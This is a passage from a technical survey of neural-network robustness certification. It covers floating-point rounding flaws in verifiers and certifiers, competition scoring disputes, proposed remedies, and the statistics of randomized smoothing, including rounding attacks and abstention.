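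The worst result in the precision row came from a configuration of β-CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, that ran in 32 bits. It was tested on a reversed version of the backdoor, which is active in both 64-bit and exact arithmetic. Its "holds" answers were therefore false even for the mathematical network, because the verifier had lost the 1 in its own calculation. Szász and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN ignores rounding errors in its arithmetic.

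The evidence for Order3 is weaker in that its backdoor never became active in any of the eight environments, so no actual run contradicted the proofs. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should reject the network anyway, because it is hard to list every order that a complicated system might use. They acknowledge that their backdoors are easy to spot because they need very large weights, but suggest spreading these weights across several layers.

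Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, isolates the deployed network's rounding more cleanly. He tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates in exact fractions and whose program comes with a machine-checked proof of correctness. This largely removes bugs and the verifier's own rounding as explanations. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. It declares an input robust if

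margin at the input > Lipschitz constant × epsilon.

The limit is usually too pessimistic, so one might hope that the slack would absorb any rounding in the network. Murray tested this on three 32-bit image classifiers, in three stages:

- **Any counterexample at all.** He found 30 per network, but only at values of epsilon between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice.
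- **Ordinary test images at the usual epsilon.** He searched the images around every certified test image and found no counterexample.
- **Altered weights.** He added a million to each unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers leave large rounding errors behind.

The altered classifier had 98.33% accuracy, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. The true numbers may be higher because his search can miss counterexamples.

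The VNN-COMP organisers ran into the problem in 2025 without anyone attacking the tools, when some counterexamples held on one machine but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier years. Kaulen and colleagues scored the contest twice, once accepting only counterexamples that violated the property when the organisers ran them, and once also accepting those that came within a millionth of violating it. Under the looser rule, they overturned 12 of NeuralSAT's proofs, 18 of CORA's, 19 of NNV's, 2 of PyRAT's and none of α,β-CROWN's. The tools ranked fifth and sixth also swapped places.

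We can't tell from these numbers which of the overturned proofs were false. On those problems, the smallest margin is so close to zero that a counterexample can work on a particular machine but not in exact arithmetic. The "holds" result and the counterexample may therefore both be correct for the version of the network that each tool analysed.

### Which network should a proof be about?

Szász and colleagues think that verifiers should target the deployed network. Users rely on the program that runs, and the backdoors show that an attacker who knows the deployment environment can make the program's behaviour differ almost arbitrarily from that of the mathematical function. Jia and Rinard similarly argue that a verifier that ignores floating point gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks.

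Most developers instead verify the mathematical function and treat floating point as an obstacle to doing so. One good reason is that the mathematical function is single and fixed, so a proof about it still holds when someone installs a new graphics processor or changes the batch size. The deployed network may not be a single function, because the order of additions can change from one run to the next. Covering every order may also take too much computation. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, and they expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment.

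Murray found no false certificates for ordinary networks at realistic values of epsilon, because rounding errors were tiny and the certified images had plenty of slack. False certificates appeared when someone had tampered with the weights. A proof about the mathematical function is therefore a reasonable guide for an organisation that trained its own network and has checked that its margins are much larger than its rounding errors. It is a poor basis for accepting a network from a stranger, who could have chosen the weights to make rounding errors large. The certifier cannot detect this, because it treats the altered and unaltered networks as nearly identical.

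Under competition rules, the organisers judge a counterexample by running the network in floating point, while a "holds" answer from most tools applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic.

### Remedies

A verifier that uses directed rounding rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its rounding errors can only make its bounds looser. Some tools already do this. MIPVerify does it in its first, interval-based step, but then passes the problem to Gurobi, which doesn't guarantee safe rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest integer programming solvers that use directed rounding throughout, which should be faster than solvers that calculate in exact fractions.

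Directed rounding doesn't prevent bugs, and on its own it doesn't guarantee that the bounds hold for the deployed network. In the example with 1, 1 and 2^24, the verifier used directed rounding, but its bounds didn't contain the deployed network's output. Jia and Rinard reject verifying a slightly larger epsilon as a fix, such as 0.1 in order to claim 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is big enough, and an attacker can scale up the rounding errors.

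If the deployed program always adds its numbers in one known order, a verifier can follow the same order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic then gives bounds that contain the program's floating-point output, provided that the verifier also uses the program's precision and accounts for its rounding rule. The guarantee no longer holds if the order, precision or rounding rule changes, so a user who moves the network to another processor, updates a library or changes the batch size may need a new proof. Fixing the order can also make the program slower on parallel hardware, and it doesn't prevent bugs in the verifier.

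Murray keeps the mathematical analysis and adds a bound on how far the floating-point output can differ from the exact one anywhere in the perturbation set. His certifier accepts an input only if its margin covers both bounds. It rejected every input for which he had found a counterexample, and the stricter test reduced verified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. Accounting for rounding can reduce verified accuracy much more in other verifiers. In 32-bit arithmetic, the graphics-processor version of ERAN, a toolkit whose verifiers also account for rounding, proved almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers that Murray tested.

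Murray's method assumes that the hardware rounds each operation in the standard way, and his certifier handles only ReLU networks without convolutions. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program without such a proof, so it could contain bugs.

Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting networks to coarser numbers so that rounding errors can be removed. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every value entering a layer is a multiple of another, each exact weighted sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. As long as the rounding error is always less than half of this product, the program can recover the exact sum by rounding to the nearest multiple. The deployed network then matches the mathematical one on any hardware that stays within this error limit. However, researchers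 know much less about training and verifying such networks, and floating-point networks already in use would first need conversion.

**Checkable proofs.** A verifier can also write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. For Network A, the proof would list the two cases, s at most 0 and s at least 0, and the lines that bound each unit in each case. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the whole square, that each line is valid and that the final bound is above zero, without having to search for a good split. This takes little arithmetic, which the checker could do exactly, so it could catch both bugs and rounding errors in the verifier.

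Isac and colleagues introduced a verifier that produces checkable proofs in 2022. Zhou and colleagues note that it extends one particular verifier, so it can't test the soundness of most others. Kaulen and colleagues list a 2025 paper by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer on generating and checking such proofs as part of a growing area of research. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT, one of the tools that gave false proofs on SoundnessBench.

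A checker can only confirm a proof about the network description it receives. If the verifier and the checker used the same faulty code to translate an average-pooling layer into equations, the checker would accept the false proofs that Zhou and colleagues found. A checker that works in exact arithmetic would also accept a correct proof for the Order3 network, because the mathematical function is robust on the images in question. Users would still need a fixed execution order or a bound on the rounding to apply that proof to the program they run.

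## Randomized smoothing: a worst-case claim with a known chance of error

A proof method has to follow the perturbation set through every layer of a network, which limits the size of the networks it can handle. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, so it works for any network that a user can run about 100,000 times per input. The resulting certificate applies to the majority vote rather than the network itself, and it has a small chance of being false.

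Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, credit Lecuyer and colleagues with the first certified classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier guarantees were smaller than necessary, and Cohen and colleagues proved the largest one that the vote alone can support. Most later work starts from their theorem.

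### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The trained network is the base classifier, f. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each input value. The smoothed classifier, g, is defined by

g(x) = the class that f returns most often on x + noise.

"Most often" refers to the exact probabilities, which nobody can compute for a realistic network.

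The theorem uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 allows one value to change by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values to change by about 8 levels each.

Suppose that f returns class A on at least a share p of the noisy copies of x, and that p is above one half. Then g returns class A for every input at a distance less than

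R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The original theorem also uses an upper limit on the share of the second most common class. In practice, people set this limit to 1 − p, which gives the simpler formula.

In the proof of the theorem, the noisy copies of x form a round cloud. If an attacker moves x by a distance t, the whole cloud moves with it. We know only that class A covers a share p of the original cloud, so we need to find the base classifier with that share for which class A loses the most votes in the move.

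The worst base classifier assigns class A to the points that are most common in the old cloud relative to the new one. For two normal clouds of the same shape, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of the move. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, with class A on the side the cloud is leaving. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best test for telling two distributions apart.

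The flat boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After a move of t, class A's share has dropped to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ),

which stays above one half as long as t is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same p keeps at least this share. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, for example, a move of 0.5 leaves class A with at least 90.8% of the votes, and R is about 1.16.

Network B from the first section has such a boundary. Its margin is positive wherever s = x1 + x2 is below 1.975 and negative wherever s is above it, including outside the original square. The distance from (0, 0) to this line is 1.975/√2, or about 1.397. With σ = 0.5, about 99.74% of the noisy copies of (0, 0) fall on the correct side, and the formula gives the same radius, 1.397. The failing corner at (1, 1) is just outside this radius, at a distance of 1.414. The noise also reaches beyond the square, where the failing region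 continues, while the uniform samples in the first section stayed inside it.

For most networks, the certified radius is smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that returns the same class for every input, but for which the theorem gives a radius arbitrarily close to zero. Smoothing is therefore incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a robust classifier.

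### From the theorem to a certificate

The share p has to come from samples. Cohen and colleagues call their procedure CERTIFY and usually run it with these settings:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input, run f on each and note the most common class.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many f assigns to that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on the class's true share that is too high with probability at most alpha, usually 0.001.
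4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise, return no answer.

Step 2 needs new samples because the class that wins the small vote in step 1 may have won by luck, and reusing those samples would inflate the estimate of its share. If step 1 picks the wrong class, the lower bound in step 3 will usually be below one half, so the procedure returns nothing.

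The lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. If k of n samples agree, the bound is the smallest true share for which the probability of seeing k or more agreements reaches alpha.

A class with true share p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. If all n samples agree, setting pⁿ equal to alpha gives a lower bound on p of alpha^(1/n). For 100,000 samples and alpha = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. The table gives approximate results for other counts.

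| Agreeing samples out of 100,000 | Lower bound on the share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29σ |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26σ |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.24σ |
| 50,400 | 0.499 | No answer |

With 100,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed the value in the first row, even if f returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues' plots of certified accuracy therefore drop to zero at this radius. The limit grows very slowly with the number of samples. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000 for 4σ and about 24 million for 5σ.

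A larger σ raises the maximum certifiable radius faster than drawing more samples does, but the added noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was correct on 67% of images, compared with 44% for σ = 1.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more cautious than alpha requires. When the true share is above 0.99993, for example, the bound can never exceed it, so the chance of error is zero instead of 0.001. Voráček adds a random draw to the calculation so that the chance of error is exactly alpha for every true share. The new bound is never worse on average, and it helps most near the ceiling.

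### Where the probability sits

A smoothing certificate covers every input within R, and it can be wrong only because of the random draws in CERTIFY. Unlucky draws can put the lower bound above the true share, and R may then be too large. Before a run, the chance of this is at most alpha. After the run, the certificate is either true or false, and as Voráček notes, the guarantee doesn't extend to an individual result. The 99.9% describes how often the procedure avoids this error.

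Alpha is only an upper limit on the rate of false certificates. Even when the lower bound is too high, the certificate may still be true, because the smoothed classifier is often more robust than the theorem guarantees.

The limit applies to each input separately, so the expected number of false certificates grows with the size of the test set. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images with alpha = 0.001, which gives at most 0.5 expected false certificates. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is at most 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. For the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the expected number at the same alpha is at most ten.

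Cohen and colleagues call the share of images that CERTIFY classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius the "approximate certified accuracy". They also derive a correction. If CERTIFY succeeds on Y of m images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true share is at least

[Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

The first α in the brackets subtracts the expected share of false certificates, and the next two terms allow for the chance that there are more than expected. With 500 images and both α and ρ set to 0.001, a reported 49% becomes a guaranteed 48.0%. With 10,000 images, the deduction is only about 0.2 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues tried the correction on their 500 images, judged the difference negligible and reported uncorrected figures in the rest of the paper.

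The correction limits how many certificates are false but doesn't identify which ones. A user who needs all 500 to hold at once can divide alpha by 500, which lowers the maximum radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

The correction also requires independent runs. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) notes that a user can save time by drawing the noise once and reusing it for every image. Each certificate is still valid at level alpha, and the limit on the expected number of false ones is unchanged. But one unlucky set of noise can produce several false certificates at once, so the formula above no longer applies. The chance of at least one false certificate among 500 could be as high as 50%.

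Repeating a run on the same input can also raise the chance of a false certificate above alpha. Suppose a user gets no certificate from 100,000 samples, draws another 100,000 and runs the test again. The chance that at least one of the two tests gives a false certificate is up to 0.002. Voráček plans for repeated tests from the start. One of his schemes tests after 2, 4, 8, 16 samples and so on, and allows the k-th test an error of alpha/(k(k + 1)). These allowances never add up to more than alpha, however long the sampling continues. The user can then stop early on inputs that are unlikely to be certified and draw more samples for borderline ones.

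### What the certificate requires

A certificate for the smoothed classifier guarantees little about the base network. For example, a base network with two inputs could be correct everywhere except in a disc of radius 0.01 around (0.5, 0). With σ = 0.5, only about 12 in 100,000 noisy copies of (0, 0) land in the disc, so CERTIFY returns a radius of about 1.7. The certified region includes the disc, where the base network is wrong. The certificate is still true, because only about 20 in 100,000 noisy copies of the disc's centre land inside the disc, so the smoothed classifier is correct even there. Someone who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base network alone has no guarantee.

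The deployed classifier also only approximates g. It draws a limited number of noisy copies of the input and takes the class predicted most often. Cohen and colleagues provide a separate procedure for this, which returns a class other than g's with probability at most alpha. An input inside the certified radius can still receive the wrong class, or no class, because of the random sampling.

The noise level σ must be the same for all inputs. The proof compares two noise distributions with the same shape but different centers, so it fails if the attacker can reach an input where σ is different.

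Results in a paper may also come from several classifiers with different noise levels. Cohen and colleagues' headline table for ImageNet lists the best σ for each radius, with 49% certified at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0, but no single classifier achieves both figures. The classifier with σ = 0.25 certifies 49% at radius 0.5 but nothing at 3.0, because it cannot certify a radius above about 0.95. The classifier with σ = 1 certifies 12% at radius 3.0 but only 38% at radius 0.5.

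The base classifier also must not depend on its earlier inputs or outputs. Voráček and Hein give the example of a program that returns class 0 on its first million calls and class 1 afterwards. CERTIFY would return a large radius for class 0, but that radius would no longer hold once the program switched to class 1. An ordinary network has no such memory, but a buyer who receives a closed program cannot assume that it has none.

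### Rounding in the noise

The proof assumes that the computer adds exact normal noise to the input. In practice, both the noise and the sum are floating-point numbers, and in 2022 two research groups used this mismatch to attack smoothing.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, mainly attacked linear classifiers and ordinary verifiers, but they also attacked randomized smoothing on 2,115 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. For each image, they found a perturbation that fooled the base network, then generated 1,000 variants of that perturbation that differed only in the last few digits of their values. The attack succeeded if any variant within the certified radius changed the smoothed classifier's answer. Success rates ranged from 0.05% to 21.11%, although alpha was 0.001 (0.1%).

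Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result, and they doubt that rounding was the cause. The attack estimated the smoothed classifier's answer by majority vote, without checking whether the margin was larger than chance would produce. It also tried up to 1,000 variants per image, so some were likely to appear to succeed by chance.

Jin and colleagues' results support this explanation. At the largest noise level, the success rate fell from 21.11% with 100 samples to 4.79% with 10,000, and at σ = 3 it fell from 8.81% to 0.38%. More samples make a vote less random but don't remove rounding errors. They also tend to increase the certified radius, which should make a genuine attack easier. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the method's chance of error.

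Voráček and Hein's attack is much harder to dismiss. Their base classifier takes a single number x, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back and returns class 1 if the result equals x. In exact arithmetic it always returns class 1, but in floating point the subtraction can lose the last digits of x, so the result may differ slightly. If x was itself produced by adding noise to 210/255, those digits are usually already gone, and the classifier returns class 1.

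With σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255 passed the check. The Clopper–Pearson bound gives a certified radius of 1.9, and a simpler bound that Voráček and Hein used in their demonstration gives 1.26. The input 0 is 0.82 away, within both radii, but 46% of its noisy copies passed, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 there. The certificate is therefore false, and the sampling error that alpha allows is not the cause.

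The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein applied the check to every pixel value at once. They raised 512 randomly chosen values of each CIFAR-10 test image by one brightness level, which moved the image by less than 0.09, well within the certified radius of 3.81 for σ = 1. The share of noisy copies that passed fell from almost 100% to 20% or less.

They then used advance knowledge of the test images to build a classifier. Its certified accuracy was 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 test images in two classes, even though every image had a counterexample within distance 1. The classifier needs only standard layers with ReLUs. A dishonest company could combine it with a normal network, so that the product behaves normally on new images and gets excellent certificates on a leaked test set.

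The attack works because the proof depends on overlap between the clouds around two nearby inputs, and rounding breaks that overlap. For a single pixel value, the clouds still overlap almost completely. But Voráček and Hein found that most brightness levels can be shifted by at most two levels so that at least 1% of the original value's rounded noisy copies could not have come from the shifted value. If this holds for half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a noisy copy of the first image could also be a noisy copy of the second is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million. The 100,000 samples around one image then carry almost no information about the other without assumptions about the network.

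Voráček and Hein's repair avoids adding noise to the image in floating point. They round each noisy pixel value to a whole brightness level, which leaves only a few thousand possible levels, each with a probability that follows from the normal distribution. Their program calculates these probabilities to high precision in advance, then uses a random 64-bit integer to pick each level directly. The method assumes only a source of fair coin flips. Across 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet-sized image, the chance that any value differs from a perfect draw is below four in a million.

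Rounding the noisy image would not by itself guarantee soundness, because standard software also makes rounding errors when it generates the normal noise. Voráček and Hein don't have an attack on smoothing that uses these errors, but in 2012 Mironov used similar errors to break the guarantees of differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise.

When noise was reused across images, the repair increased the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. Drawing new noise for every image raised it to 31.70 seconds. On 500 images, the certified accuracies of the main set of test classifiers changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. In the one-number example, the repaired procedure certified a radius of only 0.6, which correctly excludes the input 0.

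The small change in accuracy suggests that rounding in the noise rarely matters for untampered networks, as Murray found for a deterministic certifier. Voráček and Hein caution that the lack of a counterexample does not prove the standard procedure correct. Since the repair has little downside for images, there is little reason to omit it. Inputs with arbitrary real values need an extra step, such as first rounding them to a grid and subtracting the rounding distance from the radius.

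Rounding inside the base network is less of a problem for smoothing than for a verifier. The theorem allows f to be any function, even a random one, so it applies to the program the user runs, including its rounding errors. But the certificate does not automatically hold on a different machine.

### Smoothing without random sampling

CERTIFY needs samples because it cannot run the network on every possible noisy copy. Even after rounding to a few thousand levels per pixel value, a CIFAR-10 image has more than 10 to the power 10,000 of them. Derandomized smoothing replaces the normal noise with a distribution with only a small number of possible outcomes. If there are 256 outcomes, the program runs the network 256 times and calculates the exact share of outcomes assigned to each class, so it needs no confidence bound and no alpha.

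The result is a sound but incomplete proof, the same grade as one from interval arithmetic. The expected number of false certificates on a test set of 10,000 images is zero, and rerunning the procedure gives the same answer. The proof is still about the smoothed classifier.

The choice of noise limits which distance a certificate suits. Normal noise suits Euclidean distance, while Levine and Feizi's deterministic method from 2021 works for the sum of the absolute changes. Voráček and Hein describe it as the best method available for that distance at the time. A certificate for one distance gives only a weaker one for another, so derandomized smoothing cannot directly replace CERTIFY.

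### Certified accuracy in 2019 and since

Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results are still a common reference point, but later training methods have improved on them. The table compares their CIFAR-10 figures with those of classifiers that Salman and colleagues first trained on ImageNet and then trained against attacks. Both teams used the same 110-layer network design. Voráček and Hein measured the figures for Salman and colleagues' classifiers in 2022 with their repaired procedure. Each figure uses the best σ for that radius.

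| Euclidean radius | Cohen and colleagues, 10,000 images | Salman and colleagues' classifiers, 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 77.8% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 60.0% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 33.8% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 18.2% |

Training for larger radii raises certified accuracy at those radii and lowers accuracy on unattacked images. Another set of classifiers from Salman and colleagues certified 25.8% of the images at radius 1.5, but none classified more than 56% correctly even without an attack.

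More recent methods change how the base classifier handles noise but keep the same theorem. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, describe one from 2023 in which a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier processes it. The certificate then covers the vote of the diffusion model and classifier together. Däubener and colleagues also wrote that, to their knowledge, deterministic guarantees still came with lower accuracy than randomized ones. In the same year, Voráček called smoothing the strongest certification method, citing a public leaderboard.

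The comparison depends heavily on the distance. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 2/255, the changed image can be at most 2/255 × √3,072, or about 0.43, from the original in Euclidean distance. A certificate at radius 0.5 covers all these changes, so the 60.0% in the table also holds for them. That is fairly close to the 66.04% that α,β-CROWN proved for the standard-width network in Kaulen's experiment, although the networks and test images differ.

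For larger changes or larger images, the conversion is much less favourable to smoothing. Changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 require a radius of 1.74. Because an ImageNet photograph of the usual size has 150,528 values, changes of up to 2/255 require a radius of 3.04, slightly larger than the radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of images.

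## Abstention in randomized smoothing as a form of unknown

When a classifier's votes on noisy copies of an input do not produce a clear winner, a smoothing procedure abstains, returning no class and no radius. Abstention resembles a verifier's "unknown", but it has different causes and remedies. It can also happen after deployment, when a user is waiting for an answer.

### Two procedures, two rules

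PREDICT, which Cohen and colleagues use to run the smoothed classifier, and CERTIFY, which computes the radius, have different rules for abstaining.

PREDICT counts the votes for the two most common classes and computes the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. If that probability is alpha or less, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. With 100 noisy copies, alpha = 0.001 and votes for only two classes, the leading class needs at least 67 votes.

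CERTIFY instead abstains when its lower bound on the top class's share is one half or less. With 100,000 samples and alpha = 0.001, two close results turn out differently:

- **50,200 votes.** The lower bound is about 0.497, so the true share could be below one half. CERTIFY abstains.
- **50,600 votes.** The lower bound is about 0.501, and CERTIFY returns a radius of about 0.003σ.

The cutoff is about 50,490 votes. A certificate just above it has little practical value because, even with σ = 1, a radius of 0.003σ doesn't cover a change of one brightness level in a single pixel value.

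PREDICT and CERTIFY can disagree when the votes are spread over several classes. Suppose class A gets 45,000 votes, class B gets 30,000 and other classes share the remaining 25,000. PREDICT returns A because A's lead over B is far too large to be due to chance. CERTIFY abstains because A has less than half the votes.

A wrong guess in CERTIFY's first step also leads to an abstention, and wrong guesses are common when the vote is close. If A's true share is 51% and B's is 49%, B wins the first step's vote among 100 copies roughly four times in ten. If CERTIFY had picked A, it would normally have issued a certificate.

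### What more samples change

The table shows CERTIFY's result if the top class keeps the same share of the votes as the sample grows, with alpha = 0.001.

| Samples | Top class has 50.2% of the votes | Top class has 50.6% of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Bound 0.4865, abstains | Bound 0.4905, abstains |
| 100,000 | Bound 0.4971, abstains | Bound 0.5011, radius 0.003σ |
| 1,000,000 | Bound 0.5005, radius 0.001σ | Bound 0.5045, radius 0.011σ |

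CERTIFY needs about 2.39 divided by the square of the distance between the observed share and one half, so halving this distance quadruples the number of samples needed. At an observed share of 50.2%, it needs about 600,000 samples. If 50.2% is the true share, the observed share falls below it about half the time, so CERTIFY abstains in about half of all runs even with 600,000 samples.

Cohen and colleagues measured how often PREDICT abstains on ImageNet photographs, with σ = 0.25 and alpha = 0.001:

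| Noisy copies per image | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Between the first row and the last, abstentions fell by 11 percentage points. Of these, 4 points became correct answers and 7 became wrong ones, so most of these abstentions were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. The extra samples also raised the time per image from 0.15 to 15 seconds.

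### Comparison with a verifier's unknown

An abstention by CERTIFY and an "unknown" from a deterministic verifier both leave the robustness claim unresolved. The previous section mentioned a smoothed classifier that returns the same class for every input although the theorem gives it a radius close to zero. If that radius is 0.001σ, the top class has a probability of about 50.04% under the noise, and CERTIFY would need around 15 million samples to certify anything. With 100,000 samples it will almost always abstain, even though no attack can change the classifier's output.

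Enough samples will remove an abstention if the top class's true share is above one half and the first step has enough samples to pick the right class. If the share is one half or less, no number of samples will help. An "unknown" caused by loose bounds is more like this second case, because rerunning interval arithmetic on Network A gives the same range of −0.5 to 2.5. The verifier needs a tighter method, such as splitting into cases. An "unknown" caused by a time limit is closer to an abstention that more samples would remove.

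CERTIFY assumes that all the votes outside the top class could belong to a single rival, so it cannot certify an input whose top class has a share below one half. Voráček points out that a tighter method, which puts a separate upper limit on the runner-up's share, can certify some of these inputs. In the example with 45,000 and 30,000 votes, dividing alpha equally between this limit and the lower limit on the top class's share gives a radius of about 0.19σ.

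Däubener and colleagues built this into a certification procedure. They raised the first step from 100 to 1,000 samples and could then identify a runner-up with confidence in around 30% of cases. Certified accuracy improved only slightly, and part of the gain came from inputs on which CERTIFY abstains. They still recommend the procedure to practitioners.

Abstentions also differ from a deterministic "unknown" because they can change from run to run. However, repeating CERTIFY until it succeeds can raise the chance of a false certificate above alpha.

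### Sequential sampling

A fixed sample of 100,000 is far too large for most inputs and too small for a few. In Voráček's example, a class has a true share of 0.5, and the question is whether the share is above or below 0.4. After 1,000 samples, the chance of a wrong answer is already about two in a billion.

To take samples only where they are needed, he uses confidence sequences, which give a new range for the share after every sample. The probability that all of these ranges contain the true share is at least 1 − alpha.

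One of his schemes works like a betting game. Suppose the user wants to certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, which requires a top-class share above 69.1%. The game starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each new vote, the scheme estimates the share as

q = (votes for the class so far + 0.5) / (votes so far + 1).

The scheme then multiplies its wealth by q/0.691 if the next vote goes to the class and by (1 − q)/0.309 otherwise. If the true share were exactly 69.1%, the game would be fair, and the wealth would have at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. The scheme can therefore rule out 69.1% at alpha = 0.001 once its wealth reaches 1,000.

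If every vote goes to the class, this takes 25 samples. A test planned for exactly 19 samples would also have been enough, so being able to stop at any time requires six extra samples in this case.

Voráček compared his schemes with an earlier one by Horváth and colleagues. The earlier scheme tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 samples, gives each attempt a quarter of alpha, and abstains if the last attempt fails. The table gives the average number of samples needed to decide whether smoothing could certify a CIFAR-10 image at a given radius. The doubling scheme, described in the previous section, tests at growing sample sizes.

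| Radius | Horváth and colleagues | Doubling scheme | Betting scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

The savings were smaller when he retrained the network. The betting scheme then needed between 1,665 and 3,932 samples, and the earlier scheme needed between 2,266 and 4,760. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses confidence sequences, but applies them to the gap between class scores rather than to votes.

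A sequential test can end with the result that the share is too low for the chosen radius. This is a definite result about the vote, but the smoothed classifier may still be robust at that radius. When the share is very close to the threshold, the test can run for a very long time, so a user who limits the number of samples will still see some abstentions.

### How to score an abstention

Cohen and colleagues count an abstention as a failure, because they measure certified accuracy as a share of all test images. *Robust Privacy* (2026) does the same for certified results and warns that leaving out abstentions would overstate the guarantee.

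On ImageNet with 100 noisy copies, PREDICT was correct on 65% of all images but on 74% of the images it answered, so dropping abstentions overstates accuracy by about nine percentage points. Accuracy on answered images is 71% with 1,000 copies and 70% with 10,000. Dropping abstentions therefore makes accuracy appear to fall as the sample grows, although the number of correct answers rises.

In some applications, abstentions account for most of the difference between methods. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares ordinary Gaussian noise with noise tailored to network traffic. On one dataset, with a language model as the base classifier, the procedure abstained on 68% of samples with ordinary noise and 8% with tailored noise. This 60-point difference accounts for most of the 72-point gap in certified accuracy. Under ordinary noise, the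 votes were often so evenly spread that the lower bound could not exceed one half. Excluding the abstained samples would have hidden most of the advantage of the tailored noise.

There is also a case for treating abstentions more leniently. Laidlaw (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, argues that in many safety-critical applications, abstaining on an adversarial example is less harmful than giving a wrong answer. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) accordingly counts an error only if the attacker can reach an input where the classifier returns a wrong class without abstaining. By this measure, a classifier that always abstains has no errors, so the measure should be reported with the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs, counting abstentions there as failures.

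Abstentions can also make a defence look better against attacks than it is. An attack that tries to extract private information from the model's answers might fail only because the model abstained. In its attack experiments, *Robust Privacy* therefore makes the smoothed classifier always return a label.

### Pushing an input into abstention

PREDICT can abstain by chance even inside a certified radius, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause abstentions on purpose. The attacker looks for a change to the input, just inside the radius, that leaves the top class with barely more than half of the votes. PREDICT will then abstain most of the time.

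In the earlier example, the top class has a 99% share and σ = 0.5, so the certified radius is about 1.16. In the worst case, a move of 1.1 leaves that class with 55% of the votes, and PREDICT with 100 noisy copies then abstains about 99% of the time. With 10,000 copies it almost always answers, but the attacker can make it abstain again by moving closer to the edge of the radius.

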